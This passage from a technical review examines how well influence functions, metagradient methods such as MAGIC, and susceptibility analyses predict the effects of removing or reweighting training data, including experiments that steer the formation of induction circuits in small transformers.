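They measured each part in networks for regression, image classification, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three parts were the largest in every kind of network. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

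The researchers then defined a quantity that leaves out the first three parts, the *proximal Bregman response function*. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished weights, converged or not, and let $f(\theta,x)$ be the network's output for input $x$. The function gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 ,$$

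where $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$. The *Bregman divergence* $D_i$ measures how far an output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

If the loss is half the squared error, this simplifies to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. The formula no longer contains the correct answer, so it penalizes any change in the network's predictions, even one that improves them.

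The three terms therefore keep the network's predictions on the training data close to their old values, raise the loss on $z$, and keep the weights close to $\theta^s$. The proximal Bregman response function describes how the trained network would change if it had to unlearn $z$ while otherwise staying as it was, whereas leave-one-out retraining shows how the network would have turned out if it had never trained on $z$.

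To compare the two, Bae and colleagues removed 20 MNIST digits from each network's training data, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with three kinds of result.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
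| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, unrelated quantities would often give correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction, so the first two columns are little evidence of any relationship. The correlations in the last column are far outside that range. The ranking was less reliable in some networks. LeNet's rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52, so a few large effects may account for much of its correlation of 0.93.

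Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response. People had meant to use them to estimate the effect of removing training data. The proximal Bregman response is good enough for some purposes. For example, someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to know which ones the finished network depends on unusually heavily. But the response is itself a designed perturbation, since nobody trains a network on its objective. The high correlations confirm that the derivative is right for this artificial change, but it still predicts the effect of actual removal as poorly as before.

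The two studies disagree about what causes the failures. Basu and colleagues partly blame the first-order approximation, which they found less accurate in deeper networks and in networks without weight decay. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error was small and shrank as networks became wider. Basu and colleagues also report little difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished weights, while Bae and colleagues consider this choice one of the main sources of mismatch. The studies used different networks and tested few removals, so their results do not settle either point.

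### Removing groups of examples

Most later studies remove many examples at once and summarise the result with the *linear datamodeling score*. To calculate it for one test example:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the test example.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples.
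4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

Researchers usually average the score over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Removing a group of training examples produces effects that are easier to detect than those of removing one. The effects of randomly chosen examples partly cancel, so the typical difference between subsets grows with the square root of the number removed. Leaving out 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives differences about 22 times as large as leaving out one, while the noise from seeds and rounding stays about the same. If the effects add, the average Pearson correlation across random subsets is the same as the Pearson correlation across single examples.

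The effects of removing individual examples may not add up, however. If two training pictures are near-duplicates, removing one may change little because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot. Removing more data is also more likely to push the model beyond the range where a linear approximation is accurate. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. A method can therefore predict the effects of removing single examples accurately but fail on groups. It can also rank groups well despite errors on most single examples, because a few influential examples determine the ranking.

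The score measures how well the formula ranks the shifts from removing different subsets, but not how well it predicts the size of those shifts. In the model that predicts the mean, the formula underestimates the shift in $\theta$ by 20% when 20% of the data are removed. It still ranks the shifts perfectly, because the percentage error is the same for every subset of that size. The score also uses random subsets, while people usually want to remove related documents, such as everything by one author. Related documents are more likely to duplicate or reinforce one another, so a high score on random subsets is weaker evidence that the formula will work for them.

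### One fixed run or the average of many

Removing the same data can have different effects in runs with different seeds or batch orders. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error in a prediction $\hat f$ of a model's output $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The average is over seeds and batch orders. A better method can reduce the first term, but no prediction based on the data alone can reduce the second.

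This variation limits how high the linear datamodeling score can be. Suppose the average effect differs between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.02, and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would have a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of single runs. Averaging 25 runs per subset would reduce the noise to 0.01 and raise the correlation to 0.89. A low score may therefore be due to noisy retraining, a poor method, or both.

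The other solution is to fix the seed and batch order and ask what removal would have done to one particular model. With everything else fixed, the second term is zero. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define this effect for an example that the model meets at step $s$. They leave the example out of that one batch, keep every other batch the same, and compare the final losses. To first order, the change is

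$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \eta_s\, g_{\text{test}}^\top \Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\, g_s ,$$

where $g_s$ is the example's gradient at step $s$. The product describes how later training stretches or shrinks the difference. An ordinary influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives the same score to two identical documents even if one appeared on the first day of training and the other on the last.

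Wang and colleagues used an approximate version of this formula on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. The estimated influence of a batch was briefly high at the start, then low for a long time, and rose again towards the end. They also measured how much choosing training batches carefully helped at different times. Choosing them carefully during less than the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of doing so throughout, which supports the early peak. The influence curve is only an estimate, and it cannot show differences growing because of negative curvature, since the approximation to the Hessian never has negative eigenvalues.

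Someone asking why a deployed model gave a certain answer needs to know how removing data would affect that model, while someone choosing data for future models needs the average effect over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that you can get this average from accurate predictions for single runs, but you can't work out what happened in any one run from an accurate average.

### Making the training routine smooth

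A derivative predicts removal only if the response to reweighting is reasonably smooth. Suppose that reweighting some examples by $e$ changes the loss by

$$E(e)=2e+0.001\sin(10{,}000\,e).$$

The sine term never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it is so steep at zero that it raises the derivative there from 2 to 12. For $e=0.1$, the derivative predicts a change of 1.2, about six times the true change of about 0.2, even though the derivative is exact.

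In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) calculated *metagradients*, the derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as the weight of each example. For standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally useless for improving those choices.

To find better-behaved routines, they measured *metasmoothness*. Let $f(z)$ be the output of a model trained with settings $z$, let $v$ be a direction in which to change the settings, and let $h$ be a small step. The finite-difference slope is

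$$\Delta_f(z;v)=\frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h},$$

and the metasmoothness at $z$ is the rate at which this slope changes:

$$S = \left|\frac{\Delta_f(z+hv;v)-\Delta_f(z;v)}{h}\right| = \frac{|f(z+2hv)-2f(z+hv)+f(z)|}{h^2}.$$

Despite the name, a larger $S$ means a less smooth response. Measuring it takes three training runs, with changes of zero, $h$ and $2h$. The result depends on the step size $h$. With $h=0.1$, $S$ is only about 0.07 for the sine example, even though the slope varies greatly over shorter distances.

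Because $S$ is hard to interpret, Engstrom and colleagues also use a score based on the final weights. For each weight, they check whether it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. They then average the agreements (+1) and disagreements (−1), weighted by how far each weight moved overall:

$$\hat S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{h,i}-\theta_{0,i}\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{2h,i}-\theta_{h,i}\big),\qquad d_i=|\theta_{2h,i}-\theta_{0,i}|.$$

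For example, if one weight moves by +0.3 and then +0.1, and another by +0.2 and then −0.1, the score is $(0.4-0.1)/0.5=0.6$. A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in its original direction. If the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the score would be close to zero.

They applied the score to ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The designed change added random noise to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard versions of the training routine were not smooth. Two alterations made it much smoother. One was to place batch normalization, a step that rescales internal values, before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it, and the other was to scale down the network's final output. Batch size and network width also affected smoothness. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, although the most accurate versions were not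 always smooth.

Smoother routines also had more useful metagradients. The researchers used metagradients to alter training images and damage the model, and this attack worked better on smoother routines. With a smooth routine, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by corrupting a small share of the data, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. But the ResNet-9 study changed pixels along a single random direction, so its scores do not directly measure how smoothly the same routines respond to missing examples.

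### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, applies metagradients to data removal. It starts with the final training state and works backwards:

1. Calculate how the test loss depends on the final state.
2. Restore the state and batch from one step earlier.
3. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the test loss through that step.
4. Calculate how the test loss depends on the earlier state, then repeat from there.
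5. Add up each example's contributions over all steps.

The state includes the optimizer's memory as well as the weights. Saving every state would take too much storage, so the program saves only a few and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. This requires deterministic arithmetic and a fixed order of batches.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight, apart from rounding. It predicts the loss after a removal by subtracting the removed examples' derivatives from the original loss. This doesn't require damping, an inverse Hessian or the assumption that training has converged. The only other approximation is that the loss changes linearly as the removed examples' weights go from full to zero.

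Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC against EK-FAC and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients from several trained models. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 before training ResNet-9, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while the better of the other two scored about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on instructions and answers by training only small added matrices. With 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. A third test, on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, gave similar results.

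MAGIC's predictions were also nearly right in magnitude, while the other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, as expected when a straight line approximates a curve. The gap between the methods is partly due to the test, which measured the effect on one fixed run, while TRAK is designed to predict the average over many runs.

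### Whether this answers the fragility objection

MAGIC's results show that a derivative can predict the effect of removing hundreds of training examples from a deep network's data. This undermines the strongest version of the objection, that networks are too nonlinear for any first-order prediction to work. In these experiments, most of the error in earlier methods came from approximating the derivative badly. Schioppa and colleagues observed fading, but MAGIC, which follows the derivative through every training step, still made accurate predictions at the end of the runs tested.

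MAGIC's predictions hold for a training routine chosen or altered to be smooth. Someone with a model from a standard, non-smooth routine cannot use MAGIC to predict how removing data would have changed that model. They could study a smooth version instead, but they would need evidence that removing the same data has the same effect in both. To test this, they could remove the same subsets of data, retrain with both routines, and correlate the changes in loss. A high correlation would justify using the smooth version as a stand-in, but similar accuracy alone would not.

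Ilyas and Engstrom found an easier way to make training smooth, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that image classifiers are most sensitive to perturbations at the very start of training. However, the predictions then leave out any effect the data had during those first steps. This is no loss for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model anyway. Both language-model tests used fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence about pre-training, which uses most of a model's training data.

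The tests also differ in what was removed and how the networks were retrained. Basu and colleagues removed single examples and continued training from the finished weights. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of examples and repeated the training run with the same seed and batch order, which eliminates the warm-start gap and much of the noise. It is unclear how well the older methods would have done on Basu's networks under Ilyas and Engstrom's conditions, or how well MAGIC would rank the effects of removing single examples.

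The amount of computation MAGIC needs also limits where it is useful. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, this is about 15 minutes on a single processor for one image, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as training. For 1,000 test images, MAGIC would need as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the other methods would need barely more than they do for one image. To find the effect of one particular removal, retraining once without those examples takes less computation than any of these methods and gives the actual answer. MAGIC is most useful for comparing many possible removals by their effect on a few outputs.

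### Adding up derivatives along a path

Another way to deal with a curved response is to calculate the derivative at several points between the original data and the changed data. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, do this by changing the labels of training examples instead of removing them. They first adjust the trained model to do badly on the test example, while keeping its training loss low. The adjusted model's predictions become the labels of a *baseline* dataset. They then move all the labels gradually from the baseline back to their true values, and add up the effect of each example's label on the test loss along the way:

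$$I(i) = -\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1}J_i(t)\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

Here $\rho_i(t)$ is the label of example $i$ at point $t$ on the path, $J_i$ describes how that label affects the example's gradient, and $G$ is the gradient of the test loss. In theory, the examples' contributions add up exactly to the difference in test loss between the two datasets.

In the model that predicts the mean, changing the value 10 to 2 moves the mean of the four values from 4 to 2, just as removing the 10 does. For a test value of 3, the slope of the loss falls steadily from +1 to −1 along the way. Adding up the contributions along the way gives a total change of zero, which is correct, whereas using only the slope at the starting point would give −2.

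In the same model, changing the value 10 to the model's own prediction, 4, moves the mean to 2.5, which is exactly what an ordinary influence function predicts for removing the 10. Yang and colleagues prove that, for squared error in general, an influence function treats removing an example as replacing its label with the model's prediction. An example that the model already fits perfectly therefore gets a score of zero.

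This zero correctly predicts the effect of removal in Yang and colleagues' own illustration, where retraining without the example leaves the model unchanged. They nevertheless regard it as a defect, because a well-fitted example and its neighbours may still jointly support the model's predictions. Integrated Influence measures how much credit each example deserves when all the labels change together, rather than the effect of removing one example.

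They nevertheless tested the method on removal, by training a small network on 5,000 MNIST digits and retraining it on 5,000 random subsets. Integrated Influence had a linear datamodeling score of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for TracIn, 0.11 for TRAK and 0.10 for the influence function. In a linear regression with noisy training data and nearly noise-free test data, the improvement was much larger, from 0.42 to 0.77. The method was also slightly better at finding mislabelled digits.

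The best of the four scores, 0.16, still leaves nearly all of the ranking unexplained. One likely reason is that the program trains the network only briefly at each point on the path and assumes that this is enough to reach the new minimum. It also compresses the Hessian before inverting it. Adding up derivatives along a path reduces the error from treating a curve as a straight line, but it does not correct errors in the derivatives themselves.

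## Reading and changing internal structure through small data shifts

Influence functions predict changes in a model's output. A *susceptibility* is a similar first-order prediction for one component inside the model, such as an attention head. It gives the change in a quantity tied to that component when the data shift slightly towards a different kind of text. Researchers have used susceptibilities to find groups of heads that work together, then to choose data that should strengthen or weaken such a group. Retraining on those data tests whether the prediction carries over to full training.

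### Induction heads

Much of this work concerns induction heads. If a text mentions "Otto Lindqvist" and later repeats "Otto", an induction head raises the probability that "Lindqvist" comes next.

This takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Lindqvist" also holds the information that "Otto" came before. In the later layer, the induction head uses that information to attend from the second "Otto" to "Lindqvist", which it copies to the output. Together, the two kinds of head form an *induction circuit*. Researchers usually detect it with a *prefix-matching score*, which measures how much a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it earlier.

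Induction circuits tend to form abruptly, along with a sudden drop in the loss, so it is fairly easy to see whether a change to training made the circuit form earlier, later or not at all.

### From a data shift to a covariance

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a mixture of two kinds of data. Let $L$ be the loss on the usual training data and $L'$ the loss on some other data, such as computer code. If a share $h$ of the mixture is code, its loss is

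$$L_h(w) = (1-h)\,L(w) + h\,L'(w).$$

Instead of following a training run, they consider a probability distribution over weights $w$ near a trained checkpoint $w^*$:

$$p_h(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\kappa L_h(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights with a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly it stays around the checkpoint. Let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest and $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ its average over this distribution. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes as the first trace of code enters the mixture, divided by $\kappa$:

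$$\chi = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The average is a ratio of two integrals, and $h$ appears in both. Differentiating the upper one gives $-\kappa\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$, where $\Delta L = L'-L$. Differentiating the lower one, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives $+\kappa\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Therefore

$$\chi = -\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

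Every average on the right-hand side uses the unshifted data distribution, so one set of sampled weights is enough to calculate the response to any number of data shifts. A shift can be towards a single token in a particular context, and the susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens.

To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues hold all other weights at their trained values and let $\phi$ be the rise in loss, $L(w)-L(w^*)$, as the head's weights vary. For example, suppose there is only one weight and no $\gamma$ term. If the loss on the usual data has a curvature of 1, and the loss on code has its minimum at the same place but a curvature of 3, the average of $\phi$ is $1/(2\kappa(1+2h))$.

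| Share of code $h$ | First-order change in $\langle\phi\rangle$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2% | −2.0% |
| 0.1 | −20% | −16.7% |
| 0.5 | −100% | −50% |

Code constrains the weight more tightly, so the average falls and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues read a negative value as *expression*, meaning the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as *suppression*, meaning the head makes the token less likely.

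### Why local sampling is not a continuation

Baker and colleagues drew weights from the distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. They ran four chains from the checkpoint, with 100 draws per chain for the token-level results, and calculated the covariance from the sampled weights.

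This slightly resembles further training, but the differences matter for carry-over. The sampler never trains on the shifted data. It does not use the optimizer's state or the learning-rate schedule, so two checkpoints with the same weights but different Adam averages have the same susceptibilities, even though their next updates would differ. When it samples one head, the rest of the network cannot adapt. The pull towards the checkpoint also keeps the weights too close to it to form a new circuit.

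Baker and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 300, so in a direction of curvature 1 the pull toward the checkpoint is ten times as strong as the pull from the loss. In the one-weight example, a 10% share of code would then reduce the average of $\phi$ by 1.8% instead of 16.7%. Like damping in an influence function, the pull toward the checkpoint keeps the calculation stable and shrinks the predicted response.

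Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling. The effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is poorly understood, they say, and successive samples are correlated, which running several chains only partly corrects. The size of a susceptibility also depends on how far apart the two data distributions are, so they advise against comparing sizes across different shifts.

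### What the response matrix found

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. It was trained for 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including patents, emails, legal opinions and code. The *response matrix* has a row for each token, a column for each head and a susceptibility in each cell.

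They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. They standardised each column and analysed the two layers separately.

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% |

In the first component, all heads respond alike. Baker and colleagues connect this component with dividing text into words, because word beginnings and word endings have opposite signs. Part of the component may come from the estimator. One average in their formula uses samples in which every weight moves, which adds a term with almost the same pattern across tokens for every head.

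The second component gives every head in the known induction circuit a positive loading and every other head a negative one. In the data, it contrasts word endings with induction patterns, which are repeated pairs of tokens that rarely occur together in general. The second-layer heads outside the circuit are *multigram heads*, which mainly help to predict common short sequences. George Wang and colleagues had labeled the heads this way in earlier work on the same model, partly by switching heads off.

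The first component is uniform across the heads, so it cannot separate them. The second explains only 0.39% of the total variation, but it accounts for about 45% of what the first leaves unexplained in the second layer and 39% in the first layer. It also produced the known division of the heads in both layers. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so this match would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for the researchers having several components to choose from.

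### Checks on the reading

Baker and colleagues trained three more models from different seeds, and the second component again picked out the induction circuit in each. They also repeated the analysis with whole-dataset susceptibilities from 29 checkpoints. Among the second-layer heads, the multigram heads then dominated the second component and the induction heads dominated the third. This repeat used the same model, so it tests the method more than whether the finding generalizes. Redrawing the 20,000 tokens ten times changed the components little.

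For two heads and two datasets, the correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablation (switching the head off) was negligible. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation does not confirm the token-level values. The two methods do agree on how to group the heads.

Another check compared each head's average susceptibility to single tokens with its susceptibility to the whole dataset. The token average should be ten times larger, because the whole-dataset calculation used a mixture with a 10% share of the new data. The fitted slope was 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958. This supports the estimator, but it does not test whether a network responds in proportion to a 10% shift, because the factor of ten follows from the formula.

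"Expression" and "suppression" describe a head's response relative to the average token. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning*, a later paper on the same model, that every head's average susceptibility to induction patterns is positive before standardising. The heads differ in the size of the response. The negative sign that marks an induction head as "expressing" a repeated pair appears only after the average is subtracted.

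### Choosing data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse. If $\chi$ is the response matrix with heads as rows, a small reweighting of the data $dh$ changes the heads' average quantities by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

To obtain a desired change $d\mu_{\text{target}}$, they use the smallest reweighting that should produce it:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The calculation is simple when the target is a single component. Each component pairs a pattern across heads, $u$, with a pattern across tokens, $v$, and has a strength $\sigma$. Changing the heads by $u$ requires reweighting the tokens by $v/\sigma$.

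Changing a weaker component takes a larger data shift. In the original model, the first component explained 95.75% of the variation and the second 2.24%. The second is therefore about 6.5 times weaker and needs a data shift about 6.5 times larger to produce an internal change of the same size. An experimenter who targets the induction circuit is more likely to leave the linear range than one who targets the uniform response.

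### Speeding up and preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet scored each training token on the second component, using susceptibilities from the fully trained original model. Tokens in induction patterns have strongly negative scores. The researchers then trained new models from scratch with a different loss weight on these tokens. Tokens scoring below −2 received the full change in weight, tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight varied linearly with the score in between.

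They used weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4, with four seeds each. All 16 models trained for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. To save computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it. The models with a weight of 1 also trained on repeated text, so the repetition cannot explain the differences.

| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads | Final response to induction patterns | Variation in second component (one seed) |
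|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | About a tenth of normal | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | Normal | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | Slightly above normal | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | Slightly above normal | 2.16% |

The predicted sign carried over in both directions. Wang and Murfet write in their results that a weight of 0 "almost entirely" prevented induction heads, but they drop the "almost" in their conclusion. The more cautious wording is better suited to an experiment with four seeds.

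The intervention also had side effects. With a weight of 0, the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat, and the loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four. Some increase in loss is unavoidable, since repeated pairs are common in text and the training gave these models little signal for learning them.

### Linear theory or a good choice of direction

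The experiment gives good evidence that the second component identifies data that matter for the circuit, but much weaker evidence that the response is linear. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0 removed about nine-tenths of the final response to induction patterns. If the response were linear, a weight of 2 would have produced about 1.9 times the normal response, and a weight of 4 about 3.7 times. Both weights increased the response only slightly, which looks like saturation.

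The theory also cannot predict the most visible result, which is how much earlier a circuit will form. A susceptibility describes how an average would change around one finished checkpoint, and it contains no training steps. Wang and Murfet took a direction measured at the end of one run and applied it from the start of other runs, before the heads had specialised. The direction still worked, which is encouraging for carry-over but does not show that the derivative was accurate at the beginning of training.

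A simpler explanation also fits these results. A model that gets no reward for predicting repeated pairs is unlikely to develop a circuit for them, and with extra reward, it should develop the circuit sooner. Anyone who knew what an induction head does could have predicted this without a response matrix. Wang and Murfet made two other changes by hand in this way, shortening runs of spaces in one dataset and lengthening runs of closing braces in another. Both changes affected how the model's susceptibilities were organised, as they expected.

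Two further masks would help separate these accounts. One would reweight an equal number of random tokens with similar losses. Wang and Murfet do not report this control, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation because raising and lowering the weight had opposite effects. The other would select repeated pairs with a simple text search. If that mask worked just as well, the susceptibilities would have been a valid way to find the right tokens, but one that required far more computation than necessary. Calculating them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

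To test the linear theory itself, an experimenter would use weights such as 0.9 and 1.1, predict the change in each head before retraining, and apply the halving and sign-reversal tests. This experiment tested only one component, so checking the predicted ranking of effects would require testing several.

### Choosing between two algorithms

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to influence which of two algorithms a model learns. They used a task from Li and colleagues, in which small transformers judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data omit incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((", so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted sequences can show which algorithm a model learned, because only a model that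 checks nesting rejects them.

Wang and Murfet used the *local learning coefficient* to predict which algorithm training would favour. The coefficient is low when many nearby weights work almost as well as the trained ones. They estimate it as $\kappa\,(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*))$, which is $\kappa$ times the same average rise in loss as before. Under Bayesian statistics, if two solutions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by $\Delta\lambda$, the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that ordinary training follows these odds.

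Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training sequences affected the coefficient in three models that checked nesting and three that mostly counted. The sequences whose effects differed most between the two groups of models had recognisable patterns. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening parentheses along the way. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new sequences of each kind and replaced other incorrect sequences with them. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten data orders.

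| Training data | Predicted effect on the coefficient | Measured effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, barely changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count, and both the mechanism and the outcome matched the prediction. With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned to check nesting, as intended, but the coefficients did not change in the intended way. The two datasets also serve as controls for each other, because both replaced a large part of the incorrect examples with many copies of new ones but moved the models in opposite directions.

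Wang and Murfet suggest that the unexpected route may reflect the limits of the linear approximation, since their changes were finite. They were also large. The new "almost nested" sequences made up about 18% of the training data, and the "almost equal" ones more than a third. (The reported counts for the latter do not quite add up: four copies of 19,000 sequences make 76,000, but they removed only 67,100.)

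The selection rule is another possible explanation. Wang and Murfet chose sequences by the gap between the two susceptibilities, and a sequence can have a large gap either because it raises the coefficient for counting or because it lowers the coefficient for nesting. They measured something close to the second effect, so the result may not contradict the linear theory. They could check this by summing the susceptibilities of the sequences they used and comparing the total with the measured change, starting with a 1% replacement.

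Wang and Murfet note that their theory assumes infinitesimal changes, whereas practical changes are finite, and that it remains important to understand when the approximation fails. Biderman and colleagues point out that, in training research generally, someone could find a procedure that reliably produces a desired property without knowing why it works, and the "almost equal" dataset is a small example of this.

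### Holding part of a circuit fixed

*Clamping*, a much larger intervention, fixes some of a network's internal values throughout training. Singh and colleagues used it to find out why induction circuits form suddenly.

Singh and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image that matched one of them. The model had to give the matching image's label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. A circuit that solves this task has to record which image came before each label, match the final image to the earlier one, and copy its label to the output. Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of this process so that they worked perfectly from the first training step.

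| Part clamped | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Similar |
| Whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smoothly |
| Previous-token step and copying | Almost smoothly |

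They conclude that the sudden drop comes from three parts that depend on one another. As a simple example, suppose a model has three parameters that each start at 0.1, and their product $abc$ has to reach 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent moves $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$, which is about 0.01 at the start. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the starting rate is 0.9, or 90 times faster, and $a$ approaches its target smoothly. Without the clamp, all three parameters grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up, and the loss then drops suddenly.

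Clamping shows what a part can learn when the others already work. In ordinary training the other parts don't work perfectly from step 1, so the speed of the clamped run does not carry over, but some of the conclusions may. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes or labels, the full circuit formed later in unclamped training. In the clamped runs, more classes made matching take longer but not copying, and with more labels the reverse was true. The clamped runs thus offer an explanation for the delays in unclamped training.

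The clamping method can affect the result. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer's weights at values from a finished network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same seed. Networks trained from different seeds store the same information along different internal directions, which a new second layer has to find. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped internal values instead of weights. But their clamp on the previous-token step supplied information in a cleaner form than an ordinary first layer would, and forcing every first-layer head into the same pattern severely slowed learning.

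### Watching ordinary runs

A *progress measure* tracks part of a network through an unaltered run. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, temporarily replaced the induction head's attention with a perfect pattern, and measured the loss. The remaining loss came mainly from imperfect copying. It dropped suddenly across the checkpoints, whereas copying improved smoothly when they clamped the same pattern throughout training.

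Both curves can be correct. In the ordinary run, copying could not receive much useful gradient until matching had begun to work. The progress measure shows when copying developed in that run, while clamping shows how it develops when matching is already perfect. Singh and colleagues prefer clamping for finding causes, because a progress measure is correlational even if it involves intervening at each checkpoint. But the progress measure is more direct evidence about the timing of ordinary learning. It also needs only saved checkpoints, so it is practical for models too large to retrain.

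Comparing seeds shows which findings are general to the training process and which are specific to one run. Baker and colleagues examined four models, numbering the second-layer heads from 0 to 7. The induction heads were 6 and 7 in one model, 0 in another, 6 in a third, and 1 and 3 in the last. Training produced an induction circuit in all four models, but head 7 became an induction head in only one. Biderman and colleagues cite similar results from larger studies, in which the overall mechanism was often stable across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons involved kept changing.

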